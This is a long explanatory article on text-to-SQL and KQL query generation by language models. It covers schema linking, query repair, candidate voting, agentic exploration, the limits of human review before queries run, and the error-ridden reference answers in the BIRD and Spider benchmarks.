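# Turning plain-language requests into executable queries, and when to run them without review

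## What does it mean to turn a plain-language request into a query and run it?

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language of relational databases, which hold their data in tables of rows and columns. A person types a question, a language model writes the query, and the database runs it and returns rows. Language models now also write queries in other languages, including those that librarians use to search the medical literature and those that security teams use to look for intruders in logs. A *generated query* is a search expression in a formal language that a model writes from a plain-language request.

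Turning plain-language requests into queries is appealing because SQL takes time to learn, and many people who need an answer from a database never learned it. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites an industry estimate that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business intelligence tools, but only 21% feel confident working with data.

### From a sentence to rows

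Take the request "show failed logins from the last 24 hours". Suppose a company records every login attempt in a table called `logins` and keeps a second table, `staff`, with one row per employee. (Both tables are invented for this example.)

```
logins   login_time (timestamp), username (text), ip_address (text),
         result (text: 'success', 'failure' or 'locked')
staff    username (text), department (text)
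```

This description is the *schema*: the tables, their columns, the type of data in each column, and how the tables connect. Here they connect through `username`, which appears in both. The model needs the schema because the request contains no hint that the table is called `logins`, or that a bad password leaves the word "failure" in a column called `result`. Given both, a model might write this:

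```
SELECT login_time, username, ip_address
FROM logins
WHERE result = 'failure'
  AND login_time > NOW() - INTERVAL '24 hours'
ORDER BY login_time DESC;
```

The SELECT line picks the columns to display, and FROM names the table. WHERE begins a *filter*, a condition that keeps some rows and drops the rest; this one keeps attempts with the result "failure". The AND line adds a condition on time: `NOW()` is the present moment, subtracting 24 hours gives the same moment yesterday, and only later attempts pass. ORDER BY puts the newest first. At nine in the morning on 4 December, the screen might show:

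| login_time | username | ip_address |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Dec, 08:51 | mgarcia | 10.0.4.17 |
| 3 Dec, 22:14 | tchen | 203.0.113.9 |
| 3 Dec, 22:13 | tchen | 203.0.113.9 |

In many security teams the query would be in KQL, the Kusto Query Language, which searches security logs in Microsoft products:

```
logins
| where login_time > ago(24h)
| where result == "failure"
| project login_time, username, ip_address
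| sort by login_time desc
```

A KQL query starts with a table and passes its rows through a series of steps separated by vertical bars. Its `project` step does what SELECT does in SQL. *NL2KQL* (Tang, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons why KQL is harder than SQL for a model, even though the two languages look similar. A Kusto database has no declared keys to show which column in one table matches which column in another, and log tables often repeat the same columns, so the schema gives fewer clues about how tables connect.

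Those connections matter as soon as the request becomes slightly more complex. Answering "Which departments had the most failed logins?" requires the department, which is in the other table.

```
SELECT staff.department, COUNT(*) AS failures
FROM logins
JOIN staff ON logins.username = staff.username
WHERE logins.result = 'failure'
  AND logins.login_time > NOW() - INTERVAL '24 hours'
GROUP BY staff.department
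ORDER BY failures DESC;
```

The JOIN line pairs each login attempt with the `staff` row that has the same username, which is called a *join*. GROUP BY then groups the pairs by department, and `COUNT(*)` counts the pairs in each group. Reducing many rows to a count, a sum or an average is called *aggregation*. If an attacker tried a username that no employee has, this join leaves the attempt out of the count because no row in `staff` matches it.

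Dave and colleagues formulate the task as finding the query *Q* with the highest probability given a question *q* and a schema *S*, Pr(*Q* | *q*, *S*). They count the query as correct only if its result matches what the question asked for, which the most probable query may not do. Tang and colleagues require a KQL query to be valid for the schema and to return results that match the user's intent. A program can check validity, but it can't check intent in the same way, because the intent is in the user's head and only partly in the sentence.

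A query can be valid and still return results far from the correct ones. Researchers who tested their own system, built on GPT-4, found that about 96% of the queries it generated were valid for the schema. They also compared the rows each query returned with those from a *reference query*, which a security analyst had written as the right answer. The number of rows the two results shared, divided by the number that appeared in either, averaged 0.53, where 1 means identical rows.

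Some problems start with the request itself. This one doesn't say whether an attempt on an account that is already locked counts as a failed login. The first query leaves such attempts out because the table labels them "locked", but a security analyst might well want them. This is a *silent choice*, a point that the request leaves open and the model settles without telling the user.

### Literature searches and standing rules

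A researcher who wants studies of exercise as a treatment for depression in teenagers needs a Boolean query, which combines search terms with AND, OR and NOT:

```
(exercise OR "physical activity" OR running)
AND (depression OR depressive)
AND (adolescen* OR teen* OR youth)
```

Each pair of parentheses groups different words for one idea, the asterisk stands for any ending, and a record must match at least one term in every group. Titles and abstracts take the place of the columns above. Success is measured differently here, by *recall*, the share of all relevant records that the search finds, and *precision*, the share of the records found that are relevant. If a trial of yoga never uses the words "exercise", "physical activity" or "running", this search misses it, and nothing on the results page shows that it is missing.

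A *standing rule* is a query that someone saves to run repeatedly, and that raises an alert or triggers an action when it matches. The failed-login query becomes one with a shorter window and two more lines:

```
logins
| where login_time > ago(1h)
| where result == "failure"
| summarize failures = count() by username
| where failures > 10
```

`summarize` is KQL's aggregation operator. The rule runs every hour and raises an alert for any account with more than ten failures. In most hours it returns nothing, so if a mistake in the filter makes it miss failures, the empty result can look normal.

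### Wrong queries and harmful queries

Deciding whether to run a generated query means judging separately whether it answers the user's request and whether running it can do harm.

Suppose the model had written the time condition as `login_time >= CURRENT_DATE`. `CURRENT_DATE` means midnight this morning, so at nine o'clock the query covers nine hours instead of 24, and the list omits both attempts on tchen's account. The one remaining row is a real failed login, and the query has changed nothing in the database. This is a *silent error*, a query that runs and returns a plausible but wrong result.

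Older systems could make errors that were easier to notice. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, a survey by Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), mentions an interface that was asked for the titles of employees in Los Angeles and reported the state where each employee worked, because it had matched "in" to the postal code for Indiana. A user who wanted job titles would notice that error at once.

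Now take a different request, "delete the login records older than 24 hours", and this query:

```
DELETE FROM logins
WHERE login_time < NOW() - INTERVAL '24 hours';
```

The query does exactly what the user asked, but it also permanently destroys the evidence of anything that happened last week, unless the company keeps a backup. Queries that only read data can also do harm, for instance by showing salaries to someone who should not see them.

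An example in the same survey falls between the two. A database links employees to managers only through their departments. Brown and Smith both work in sales, which Jones manages. A user asks to change Brown's manager from Jones to Baker, and the interface makes Baker the manager of sales. This also changes Smith's manager, which the user did not request. The interface could instead have moved Brown to marketing, which Baker already managed. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a system, PIQUET, that would prefer the move because it has fewer side effects on what the user has seen so far, a list of employees and managers. But the move also takes Brown out of sales, which the user did not request either.

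It helps to separate the questions because they have different remedies. If the company gives the model a read-only database account, the deletion fails, but the midnight filter still runs. A more accurate model would get the time window right, but it would also carry out an unwise deletion more reliably.

### Who receives the answer

How much a wrong query matters depends a good deal on who, or what, is at the other end.

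A security analyst who knows SQL can read the query before trusting the list. If the analyst does read it, `CURRENT_DATE` is easy to see and takes seconds to correct.

A manager who sees only the result has no such chance. In *Never the Number*, Wu (2026) describes a regional sales manager who wants to know which store sold the most of some product last week. The answer depends on which of several tables holds weekly figures, on the company's fiscal calendar, and on which of a dozen ways of classifying stores she means. She sees only a store and a number, and the system presents a wrong number in the same format and with the same confidence as a right one. Wu argues that a system has "removed the analyst and kept the uncertainty" if it is right 85% of the time but cannot indicate which 85%.

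Wu draws on experience with a production system at Apple and publishes no accuracy figures, but an older experiment is relevant. For *Constructing an Interactive Natural Language Interface for Relational Databases* (2014), Li and Jagadish recruited 14 people with little knowledge of SQL to query a database of academic papers in English. In one part of the study, participants saw no explanation of how the system had interpreted their questions, and they completed 64 of 98 tasks. They noticed seven of the thirty-odd failures, five of them only because the result was empty. Most of the wrong answers they missed were aggregates, such as counts, where a bare number like "5" gives the user nothing to check.

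The third kind of user is a program that acts on the result. For example, a script might take the list of failed logins every morning and lock each account that appears more than once. The midnight filter would cause it to leave tchen's account open, while a filter that is too loose would cause it to lock out half the sales department before anyone had looked at the results. Wu puts such a program in the same position as the manager, but with less recourse, and adds that people can dispute a wrong figure later, whereas an action has already happened.

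### From moon rocks to language models

Researchers were building natural-language interfaces to databases by the late 1960s. The best known early one, LUNAR, took English questions about the chemistry of moon rocks. Its successors often relied on grammars written for one subject, so a new database needed a new grammar. In 1985 the firm Ovum expected such interfaces to be a standard option by 1987, but a decade later Androutsopoulos and colleagues found that people treated them as exotic. A common complaint was that users could not tell which wordings a system could handle. MASQUE, for example, could handle a question about countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" but failed if the user left out the second "bordering".

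Designers had to choose between coverage and correctness. The Los Angeles interface relied on loose pattern matching, which often produces a reasonable answer to phrasings nobody planned for but sometimes misreads a request, as when it took "in" to mean Indiana. At the other extreme, NLMENU made users assemble each question from words on the screen, so they could enter only questions it could process.

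Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz (2003) gave the strict option a mathematical form in *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*. Their system, PRECISE, answered only questions they called semantically tractable. Roughly, every word that carries meaning must match an element of the database, one for one, and the matches must fit together. They proved that PRECISE finds every valid reading of such a question and no invalid ones. In tests on three databases, 97% of questions about restaurants, 88% about jobs and 77.5% about geography were tractable, and PRECISE made no mistakes. It declined the rest and asked the user to rephrase. For example, it declined a question about the neighbourhoods of Chicago because its lexicon did not contain the word "neighborhood". Declining to answer instead of returning a doubtful result is now known as *abstention*. The proof takes the lexicon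 and the sentence parser as given, so an error in either can still produce a wrong query.

Li and Jagadish's system, NaLIR, took a middle way. Where PRECISE would refuse a question, NaLIR explained in English how it had interpreted the question and offered alternatives. With this help, participants in the same study completed 88 of 98 tasks, up from 64 without it. Participants still accepted four wrong answers, and the hard tasks they completed took an average of 103 seconds each, about twice as long as without the help.

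By then the field was moving from hand-written rules to systems that learn from examples. Dave and colleagues trace this shift through neural networks trained on pairs of questions and queries to today's large language models, some of which work as agents that run a query, look at the result and try again. Coverage is less of an obstacle now, because a current model will write a query for almost any phrasing of almost any question. But language models lack PRECISE's guarantee that it would stop at a word it did not know, and can instead carry on and write something plausible. Wu proposes a partial return to the strict tradition, in which a model may interpret the question and word the reply, but ordinary code writes the query from a fixed set of question types and declines everything else.

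## How does a system build the query?

Most current systems build a query in stages. They select the tables and columns that the request seems to need, look up values stored in them, and find a few example queries to show the model. The model then writes one or more candidate queries, other software checks and repairs them, and the system chooses one and runs it. Each stage removes some errors, but those that remain are mostly errors of meaning, which neither a parser nor a database can detect.

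NL2KQL, which Tang and colleagues built for Microsoft's security logs, is a good example because they measured how much worse it performed without each of its parts. This 2024 design uses the language model to write one query per request and checks that query without running it. Many newer systems generate several queries per request, and some run dozens before returning an answer.

### Finding the tables and columns

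*Schema linking* means matching the words of a request to tables and columns. Two small tables like `logins` and `staff` fit easily in the prompt, the text that the model receives, but real databases often don't. The Microsoft Defender database in Tang and colleagues' tests has 29 tables, several with more than 40 columns. The business databases in *APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) averaged 3,430 columns.

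NL2KQL uses a language model to summarize in advance when each table would be useful. A second model turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a request arrives, a component called the schema refiner removes the tables the user has no permission to read. It then compares the request's embedding with those of the remaining tables and passes the closest ones, nine at most, with all their columns to the model that writes the query.

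Without a schema in the prompt, models invent table and column names. Muzammil, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models*, tested five small models on writing KQL queries this way. For each model, fewer than 3% of the queries were valid for the real tables and columns. When the prompt included tables and examples selected in the style of NL2KQL, the share rose to between 28% and 71%.

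The selection can also leave out a table that the query needs. The risk is greatest for tables that only connect two others, since they may share no words with the request. Cao and colleagues' system, APEX-SQL, guards against this with two passes over the schema, one that lists columns to delete and one that lists columns to keep. It removes a column only if the column is on the delete list and not on the keep list. The two passes together kept every necessary column for 97.5% of 120 questions, compared with 93.3% for the keep list alone and 80.8% for the delete list alone.

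### Looking up values and examples

A model that knows only the column names can easily produce a silent error. If a user writes "failed" but the `result` column contains "failure", the filter `result = 'failed'` is valid SQL but returns nothing. For columns with few distinct values, NL2KQL keeps a list of the values and adds up to five per column to the prompt, again chosen by similarity to the request. Columns such as usernames have too many values to list. According to Dave and colleagues, CHASE-SQL uses hashing to retrieve the relevant values from the database.

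A lookup of either kind prevents the wrong spelling, but it leaves the silent choice about locked accounts to the model.

NL2KQL also shows the model two examples, each a request paired with a KQL query. A language model produced these examples too, by writing a query for randomly chosen tables, describing it in English, and then writing a second query with that description in its prompt. Tang and colleagues kept an example only if both queries passed the KQL parser and their text overlapped by at least 70%. This comparison filters out vague descriptions, but it is less likely to catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats when describing a query and when writing one, such as taking "failed" to exclude locked accounts.

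NL2KQL chooses which examples to show by comparing the new request with the requests in its collection. DAIL-SQL, another system in Dave and colleagues' survey, removes subject-specific words before comparing requests, and also compares the rough structure of the queries. A request for failed logins by department could then retrieve an example about late deliveries by region, because both need the same kind of join and count.

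Examples can mislead a system as well as help it. NL2KQL chose tables slightly better without examples, and Tang and colleagues suspect that the examples influenced its choices when they were included.

### Writing a query that parses

A language model writes a query one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Constrained decoding* limits which tokens it can choose. PICARD, an influential early system, appeared in 2021. According to Muzammil and colleagues, it parses the unfinished query as the model writes and rejects any token that cannot lead to a valid query matching the schema. After `SELECT login_time FROM`, for example, the model could continue with `logins` but not with `events`, because the schema has no `events` table.

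The method guarantees well-formed SQL. But `login_time >= CURRENT_DATE` is well-formed too, so PICARD would accept the midnight filter.

NL2KQL lets the model finish and checks the query afterwards. Its prompt contains a short guide to KQL and asks the model to plan before it writes. Tang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one or more parts:

| Version | Queries that parse | Queries that fit the schema | Overlap with the reference rows |
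|---|---|---|---|
| Full NL2KQL | 98.8% | 96.0% | 0.534 |
| Without the repair step | 98.6% | 94.0% | 0.527 |
| Without examples | 98.3% | 95.4% | 0.499 |
| Whole schema instead of a selection | 98.4% | 92.1% | 0.480 |
| No schema | 98.5% | 66.3% | 0.333 |
| GPT-4 with only the KQL guide | 95.9% | 34.1% | 0.173 |
| GPT-4 with only the request | 65.1% | 15.9% | 0.080 |

With the guide alone, almost every query parses, but the rows returned overlap little with the correct ones. Adding the schema greatly improves the results in both of the other columns. Supplying only the relevant tables works better than supplying all of them, probably because irrelevant tables give the model more chances to pick the wrong one.

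### Repairing errors

NL2KQL's repair step, the query refiner, checks for errors with Microsoft's KQL parser. It replaces the name of a nonexistent column or table with a real one if their embeddings are very similar. It also applies a few fixed rules, such as adding a missing `summarize` where the query counts something.

As the table shows, this step raised the share of queries that fit the schema by two percentage points and barely changed the rows they returned. A substitution can even turn an obvious error into a silent one. For example, Defender's `DeviceEvents` table has one column for the name of an event's file and another for the name of the program that started the event. If the model writes `ProcessFileName`, which matches neither, substituting either column would make the query valid, but only one would answer the request.

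Many SQL systems run the candidate query and give the model any error message. If the model writes `SELECT department FROM logins`, the database returns an error because the column does not exist, and on the next attempt the model may join the `staff` table. A filter that wrongly starts at midnight produces no error, so nothing prompts the model to correct it.

Some systems, including MAC-SQL, which Dave and colleagues describe, also retry when a query returns an empty result. That would catch `result = 'failed'`. But an empty result is correct when nobody failed to log in, and a system that keeps rewriting a correct query until it returns something will end up answering a different question.

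Muzammil and colleagues replaced NL2KQL's repair rules with a larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which corrects queries drafted by a small model. When the larger model relied only on its general knowledge of KQL, 54% of the final queries fitted the schema, compared with 91% when it also received the relevant tables and columns. The share of valid queries fell from 75% to 60% after the researchers added rules about columns and tables to the small model's prompt, so these instructions were not a substitute for a check.

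The two-model design is also cheap, processing 230 requests for $0.21, compared with $3.00 for the researchers' version of NL2KQL with GPT-4o. Repair has limits, though. In a request that the paper traces from start to finish, the draft did not parse and Gemini fixed the faulty line, but the repaired query filtered the right table on the wrong column. Muzammil and colleagues point out that in security work, such a filter can return no rows and leave a real threat undetected.

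### Letting ordinary code write the query

Another way to avoid malformed queries is to stop the model from writing them. The model, or a set of rules, fills in an *intermediate representation*, a structured description of what the query should do, and ordinary code turns that into SQL. For the failed-login request it might look like this:

```
table:    logins
columns:  login_time, username, ip_address
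filters:  result is 'failure'; login_time in last 24 hours
sort:     login_time, newest first
```

The code that follows always produces the same query from the same description, and it cannot omit a comma or use a keyword that doesn't exist. It can also produce queries in more than one language from the same description. *text2ql* (Kumar, 2026) presents a system that produces either SQL or GraphQL, a language many web services use for data requests.

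Kumar's main example also shows that the method cannot fix an incomplete intermediate representation. The request is for "my top 5 holdings" with active status, in order of market value. The representation records the table, columns, status filter, order and limit of five, but nothing for the word "my". If the table holds many customers' investments, the resulting SQL lists the five largest active holdings across all customers, even though the code translated the representation correctly.

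text2ql can also work without a language model, using rules to fill in the description. Kumar reports 100% "execution accuracy" for this mode on 100 benchmark questions, a term that usually means that the results match those of a reference query. But the structure of the queries matched the reference only 32% to 52% of the time, and the system returns a query for every request, even one it cannot resolve. The 100% therefore probably means that every query ran, which says little about whether the answers were right.

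A much larger example is CoeusBI, which thousands of people at the Chinese technology company Baidu use every day. Lian, Li and colleagues found in *CoeusBI* that 90.8% of the reference queries from one part of the business needed a join, the operation that is hardest for models to get right there. CoeusBI therefore prepares *views* in advance. A view is a saved query that behaves like a table, so if the view already contains the join, the model only has to choose columns from it. The model writes an intermediate representation, and a compiler turns it into the version of SQL that the database uses. When a user asks a follow-up question, the system can edit the previous representation instead of starting again.

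As Lian and colleagues say, the compiler eliminates the risk of hallucination when the system writes the final SQL. The model can still choose the wrong column, however, and the views in one of Baidu's datasets average 219 columns. Because the joins are prepared in advance, a mistake in a view also affects every query that uses it.

An intermediate representation can express only what its designers provided for. Wu's fixed set of question types has this limit, but it makes the queries more predictable.

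### Choosing among several candidates

A model can write different queries for the same request on different attempts. Many systems therefore generate several candidates, run them all and return the most common result. Candidates count as agreeing if their results match, even if their SQL differs.

Suppose a user asks "How many logins failed in the last 24 hours?" at nine in the morning. The `logins` table contains the three failures from the earlier example, and this time also two attempts on locked accounts. The model writes eight queries:

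| Queries | What they count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | "failure" in the last 24 hours | 3 |
| 2 | anything except "success" in the last 24 hours | 5 |
| 1 | "failure" since midnight | 1 |
| 1 | a column that does not exist | error |

The system returns 3. The vote has removed the midnight filter and the invented column, which each appeared once. But if the user wanted to include locked accounts, the right answer was 5, which lost the vote four to two. Voting filters out mistakes that a model makes occasionally, but if the model makes the same mistake most of the time, the system returns the wrong answer.

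Cao and colleagues measured how often a system generates a correct query but doesn't choose it. They gave APEX-SQL the correct tables and columns for 120 questions and had it generate eight candidate queries for each, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. At least one candidate was correct for 79.2% of the questions, but the system's final choice was correct for only 57.5%. The system therefore had a correct query but chose a wrong one for 26 questions.

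Other systems try to improve the choice among candidates. CHASE-SQL generates candidates in three ways, which should make them less likely to share a mistake, then uses a model trained for the purpose to compare them in pairs. ReViSQL, also in Dave and colleagues' survey, uses a second model to discard candidates that no longer match the user's request, then takes a vote among the rest. Either method can select a correct query that most of the candidates disagree with, but only if the model judging the candidates interprets the request more accurately than most of them do.

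### Querying the database before answering

In all the designs so far, the model learns about the data from material that someone prepared in advance, or from the results of its own attempts at an answer. *Agentic* systems let the model investigate the data before it attempts an answer. *Agentic-SQL Revisited* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2026) ranks text-to-SQL systems by the number and kind of model calls they make for each question. PICARD is at the bottom, with one constrained call. Systems that rely on a carefully written prompt come next, followed by those that make several calls in a fixed order. Agents are at the top, and they decide each step based on the results of earlier ones.

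APEX-SQL is one of these. It first writes a plan without naming tables or columns, so that a familiar-looking name does not bias the reasoning too early. It then removes irrelevant columns with the two passes described earlier and queries the remaining tables. Its instructions specify three to eight queries per table. These might show which values a column contains, whether each row stands for an order or a single item, or whether the column needed for a join is mostly empty.

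When it comes to write the SQL, the model can run more exploratory queries, revise its plan, try a query or confirm the result. For the failed-login request, it might start with:

```
SELECT DISTINCT result FROM logins;
```

This returns each different value in the column once. If the column turned out to contain the codes 0, 1 and 2 instead of words, the model could look for another column or table that explained them. APEX-SQL also uses fixed rules to suggest checks to the model. For example, if the plan involves ranking rows, it reminds the model to look for missing values in the column it will rank by.

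Exploration helped every model that Cao and colleagues tested. It raised the share of questions DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly from 39.2% to 57.5%, while the older GPT-4o improved only from 36.7% to 41.7%. The versions without exploration could already repair queries that failed to run, so the gain came from problems that repair had missed. For example, a model that explores first can find that a column contains "failure" rather than "failed" before it writes a filter that matches no rows and raises no error. Exploration can't determine whether the user counts a locked account as a failure, because that information isn't in the database.

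Exploration can also lead a system to discard columns it needs. In one test, APEX-SQL's first two passes left an average of 383 columns, and it cut these to 57 after investigating the tables. The share of questions for which it still had every necessary column fell from 97.5% to 77.5%. Without the exploratory queries, the share would have fallen to 68.3%.

Some newer agents depend on exploration even more. Dave and colleagues describe TRUST-SQL, which starts without any schema and must discover the tables by listing them, inspecting their columns and sampling rows. Before it writes a query, it has to commit to the tables and columns it has verified. In a pilot study, invented names caused 26.4% of the failures of a simpler system that only corrected its queries after running them. With the commitment step, they caused 2.8% of failures. Another agent, SQL-Trail, learns through training to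 take one or two steps on an easy question and more on a hard one, so users can't know in advance exactly how many queries a request will trigger.

Microsoft's products have moved in the same direction. *Empowering Security Copilot with NL2KQL* (xinye-tang, March 2025) explained how the company's security assistant used the system. The standalone version showed the analyst the KQL query for review, with an option to run it automatically. Microsoft has since added a Threat Hunting Agent, in preview, for investigations with several steps, and presents it as an advance on NL2KQL. The agent answers in conversation and includes the queries and their results, so the queries have already run by the time the analyst sees the results.

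A check on the final query cannot stop exploratory queries that a system has already run to build it. With NL2KQL, a person can read the query before anything touches the database. In Cao and colleagues' tests, APEX-SQL made eight attempts per question and ran an average of five to eleven exploratory queries per attempt, depending on the model. That is roughly 40 to 85 queries before it chose an answer, not counting the candidate queries themselves or the queries it would normally run to select tables.

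The final query may also look less risky than the ones before it. Suppose a manager asks for the average salary in each department. To find out how the database stores salaries, the model might first request ten rows from the payroll table, which would put ten people's salaries in its prompt. A reviewer who saw only the final query wouldn't know this. Running the queries on an isolated copy of the database would protect the original from changes, but if the copy contained real salaries, the model would still receive them. Any limit on what the model may read or change therefore has to apply to every query it sends.

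## How often is the generated query correct?

The best systems now return the expected result for a little over 80% of the questions on BIRD, a widely used public test of text-to-SQL. On a database more like a large company's, one system that scored well on a public test answered just over a quarter of the questions correctly. Both figures depend on how researchers judge answers, and a team that rechecked part of BIRD found errors in more than half of the questions it checked.

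### How execution accuracy works

A *benchmark* is a collection of test questions, each with a database and a reference query. The usual measure is *execution accuracy*, the share of generated queries whose results match those of the reference query. For each question, a scoring program runs both queries on the same test database and awards 1 if the results match and 0 if they differ. The score is the average over all N questions:

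```
execution accuracy = (1/N) × Σ match( R(g, D), R(r, D) )
```

Here g is the generated query, r is the reference query, D is the test database, and R(g, D) is the result of running g on D. Scoring programs differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results when deciding what counts as a "match" (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026, *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*).

Comparing the text of the generated query with that of the reference query would be much too strict, because SQL usually offers several ways to write the same request. In *ESQ-Bench*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested GPT-4o on 95 questions about small databases. Only six of its queries had the same wording as the reference query, but 75 returned the same rows. An ideal test would check whether the two queries return the same result on every possible database, but Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026)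 point out in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* that no program can decide this in general. Benchmarks therefore usually compare the results on just one database per question.

One database may not be enough to tell two queries apart. Suppose it contains this table of orders:

| order_id | customer | amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avila | 40 |
| 2 | Brandt | 15 |
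| 3 | Chowdhury | 60 |
| 4 | Diaz | 22 |
| 5 | Eriksen | 35 |

The question is "How many customers have placed an order?" The reference query counts distinct customers, but the model's query counts rows:

```
SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders;   -- reference query
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders;                   -- generated query
```

Both queries return 5 because nobody has ordered twice, so the scoring program marks the generated query correct. If Avila places another order, the reference query will still return 5, but the generated query will return 6. In a shop with repeat customers, the generated query would overstate the number of customers, and nothing about the result would look wrong.

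A test database with no missing values can also hide the difference between two queries. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two queries count the schools in a county, one by counting school names and the other by counting school codes. SQL's `COUNT` skips missing values when it counts a column, so on a three-row table with one missing name, the first query returns 2 and the second returns 3. If every school had a name, they would agree. ParSEval generates extra test databases with duplicates, missing values and other awkward cases, so that a wrong query is more likely to return a different result from the reference query.

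A wrong query can return the right result, and *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) gives some idea of how often. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, they had to change the data for six for this reason. One of the six asks which driver had the slowest third lap in the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and sorting text puts "11:00" before "2:05". A query that sorts the times as text still returns the right driver unless a lap takes ten minutes or more, so Jin and Zhu added a lap of eleven minutes.

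Execution accuracy can also undercount correct queries. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably produce names, ID numbers or both, but most scoring programs accept only what the single reference query returns. If the reference query is itself wrong, a correct query is marked as an error.

### Scores on public benchmarks

The BIRD benchmark contains 12,751 questions about 95 databases, from fields such as healthcare, education and hockey. According to its page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, GPT-4 scored 54.89% in July 2023, and the best entry had reached 71.83% a year later. The page lists a score of 92.96% for data engineers and database students.

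In June 2026 Google's Gemini-SQL2 took first place with 80.04% (The Decoder, *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*). GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. By late August the top leaderboard score was 82%, according to *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which puts GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s.

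Their own model, ReViSQL-K2.6, exceeded the human score when it wrote 16 queries per question and took the most common result, which cost $0.56 per question. It learned by trial and error, with a reward when its result matched that of the reference query. A wrong reference query would lead to rewards for wrong answers, so the team first had experts correct the training questions. However, the model was tested on a corrected set of BIRD questions and the people were tested on the original BIRD, so the two scores don't show that the model is better than the people were.

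Many BIRD questions also come with a note about the data that a user might not provide, for instance that "state special schools" are those with the code 31 in a certain column. In May 2024, an IBM system scored 67.86% with these notes and 57.13% without them. A manager who types a question into a chat window is unlikely to know the code, so the lower figure is more realistic unless the company has documented such codes.

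Spider 2.0 was meant to be harder than the first Spider benchmark. Its databases come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* reports that GPT-4o originally solved 10.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% on the first benchmark. The leaderboard for Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions about databases hosted on Snowflake, has since listed a score as high as 90.31%.

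Some of that rise may come from developers fitting their systems to the test. XLANG Lab published the expected answers in December 2024 so that developers could score their own systems, but developers can also use those answers to adjust a system until its output matches. Jin and Zhu found seven questions for which a query is marked correct only if it removes quotation marks from the output, although the questions don't include that instruction. A system would probably not do this without some knowledge of the expected answers.

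### Errors in the benchmarks

Jin and Zhu counted errors in 263 of 498 BIRD questions (52.8%) and 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions that had public reference queries (62.8%). An AI agent ran queries against each database and reported possible errors. Two of the researchers then judged each reported case independently, and the team looked for similar mistakes in other questions about the same database. The BIRD count also includes errors from an earlier audit. The Spider count is for the answers as of August 2025, before XLANG Lab updated them that October.

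In both benchmarks, the most common errors came from misunderstanding the data or the schema. In one BIRD database, an event can have several budget entries, but some reference queries check each entry separately instead of adding them up. Other errors came from gaps in general knowledge. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but its reference query uses a column that also includes kindergarten. Four Spider reference queries end a date range at midnight at the start of the last day, so they leave out nearly everything that happened that day. A system that included the whole day would be marked wrong.

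Jin and Zhu's audit also counted questions with more than one reasonable reading or an unclear output format, so it doesn't show that half of the reference queries are wrong. Of the 263 faulty BIRD questions, 78 had a problem of that kind. Their sample of 100 questions gives a better idea of the proportions. They corrected 48 of the questions, and changed the reference query in 41 of those. Alrashed and colleagues at Google also found many flaws in benchmarks. They examined apparent failures by a text-to-SQL system on BIRD and two other benchmarks, and traced more than two-thirds of them to the benchmarks themselves.

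Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions of their 100 questions. Twelve scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. Relative to the original scores, the changes ranged from a 7% fall to a 31% rise. CHESS went from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, and OpenSearch-SQL dropped from second to 11th.

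Some of these changes came from the mistake in the orders example. CHESS had lost the point on five questions because the reference query left DISTINCT out of a count. On two of those questions, another system, SFT CodeS-15B, had made the same mistake as the reference query and received the point. After the correction, CHESS gained those two points and SFT CodeS-15B lost them.

With only 100 questions, a score of 81% has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the new ranking is approximate. But the sample seems to have been representative. Before the corrections, the ranking on the 100 questions closely resembled the ranking on the full set of 1,534 (a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order). The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32.

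For a typical system, the corrections changed roughly 24 of the 100 marks, although the average score rose by only about eight points. About 16 answers went from wrong to right, and eight went from right to wrong. Some of these changes must come from new wording, since Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 of the questions. Even so, a mark on a single BIRD question is weak evidence of whether the query was right.

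The audit also makes the human score puzzling. If so many reference queries are wrong, people who wrote correct queries should have disagreed with them more than 7% of the time. The people tested may have made the same mistakes that appear in the reference queries, or many of the errors may not affect the result on the test data. The hidden questions used for the official human score may also be cleaner than the public ones that Jin and Zhu checked.

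### Why scores fall on company databases

A system's score on one benchmark doesn't reliably predict its score on another. Su and colleagues cite DIN-SQL, an early system built on GPT-4, which scored 85.3% on the original Spider benchmark and 55.9% on BIRD. Company databases tend to be even harder than BIRD.

Mishra and colleagues designed ESQ-Bench to measure this. They built six artificial databases in Oracle, a system common in large companies, and wrote 550 questions about them. The two smallest have 10 tables each, the next two about 50, and the largest two, for a bank and an insurer, about 170. The table shows each model's score in two ways, first as a share of the queries that ran and then as a share of all questions:

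| Model and what it received | 10 tables | About 50 tables | About 170 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with schema, queries that ran | 87.4% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with schema, all questions | 87.4% | 65.4% | 55.1% |
| GPT-4o with schema, queries that ran | 79.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| GPT-4o with schema, all questions | 78.9% | 51.3% | 50.7% |
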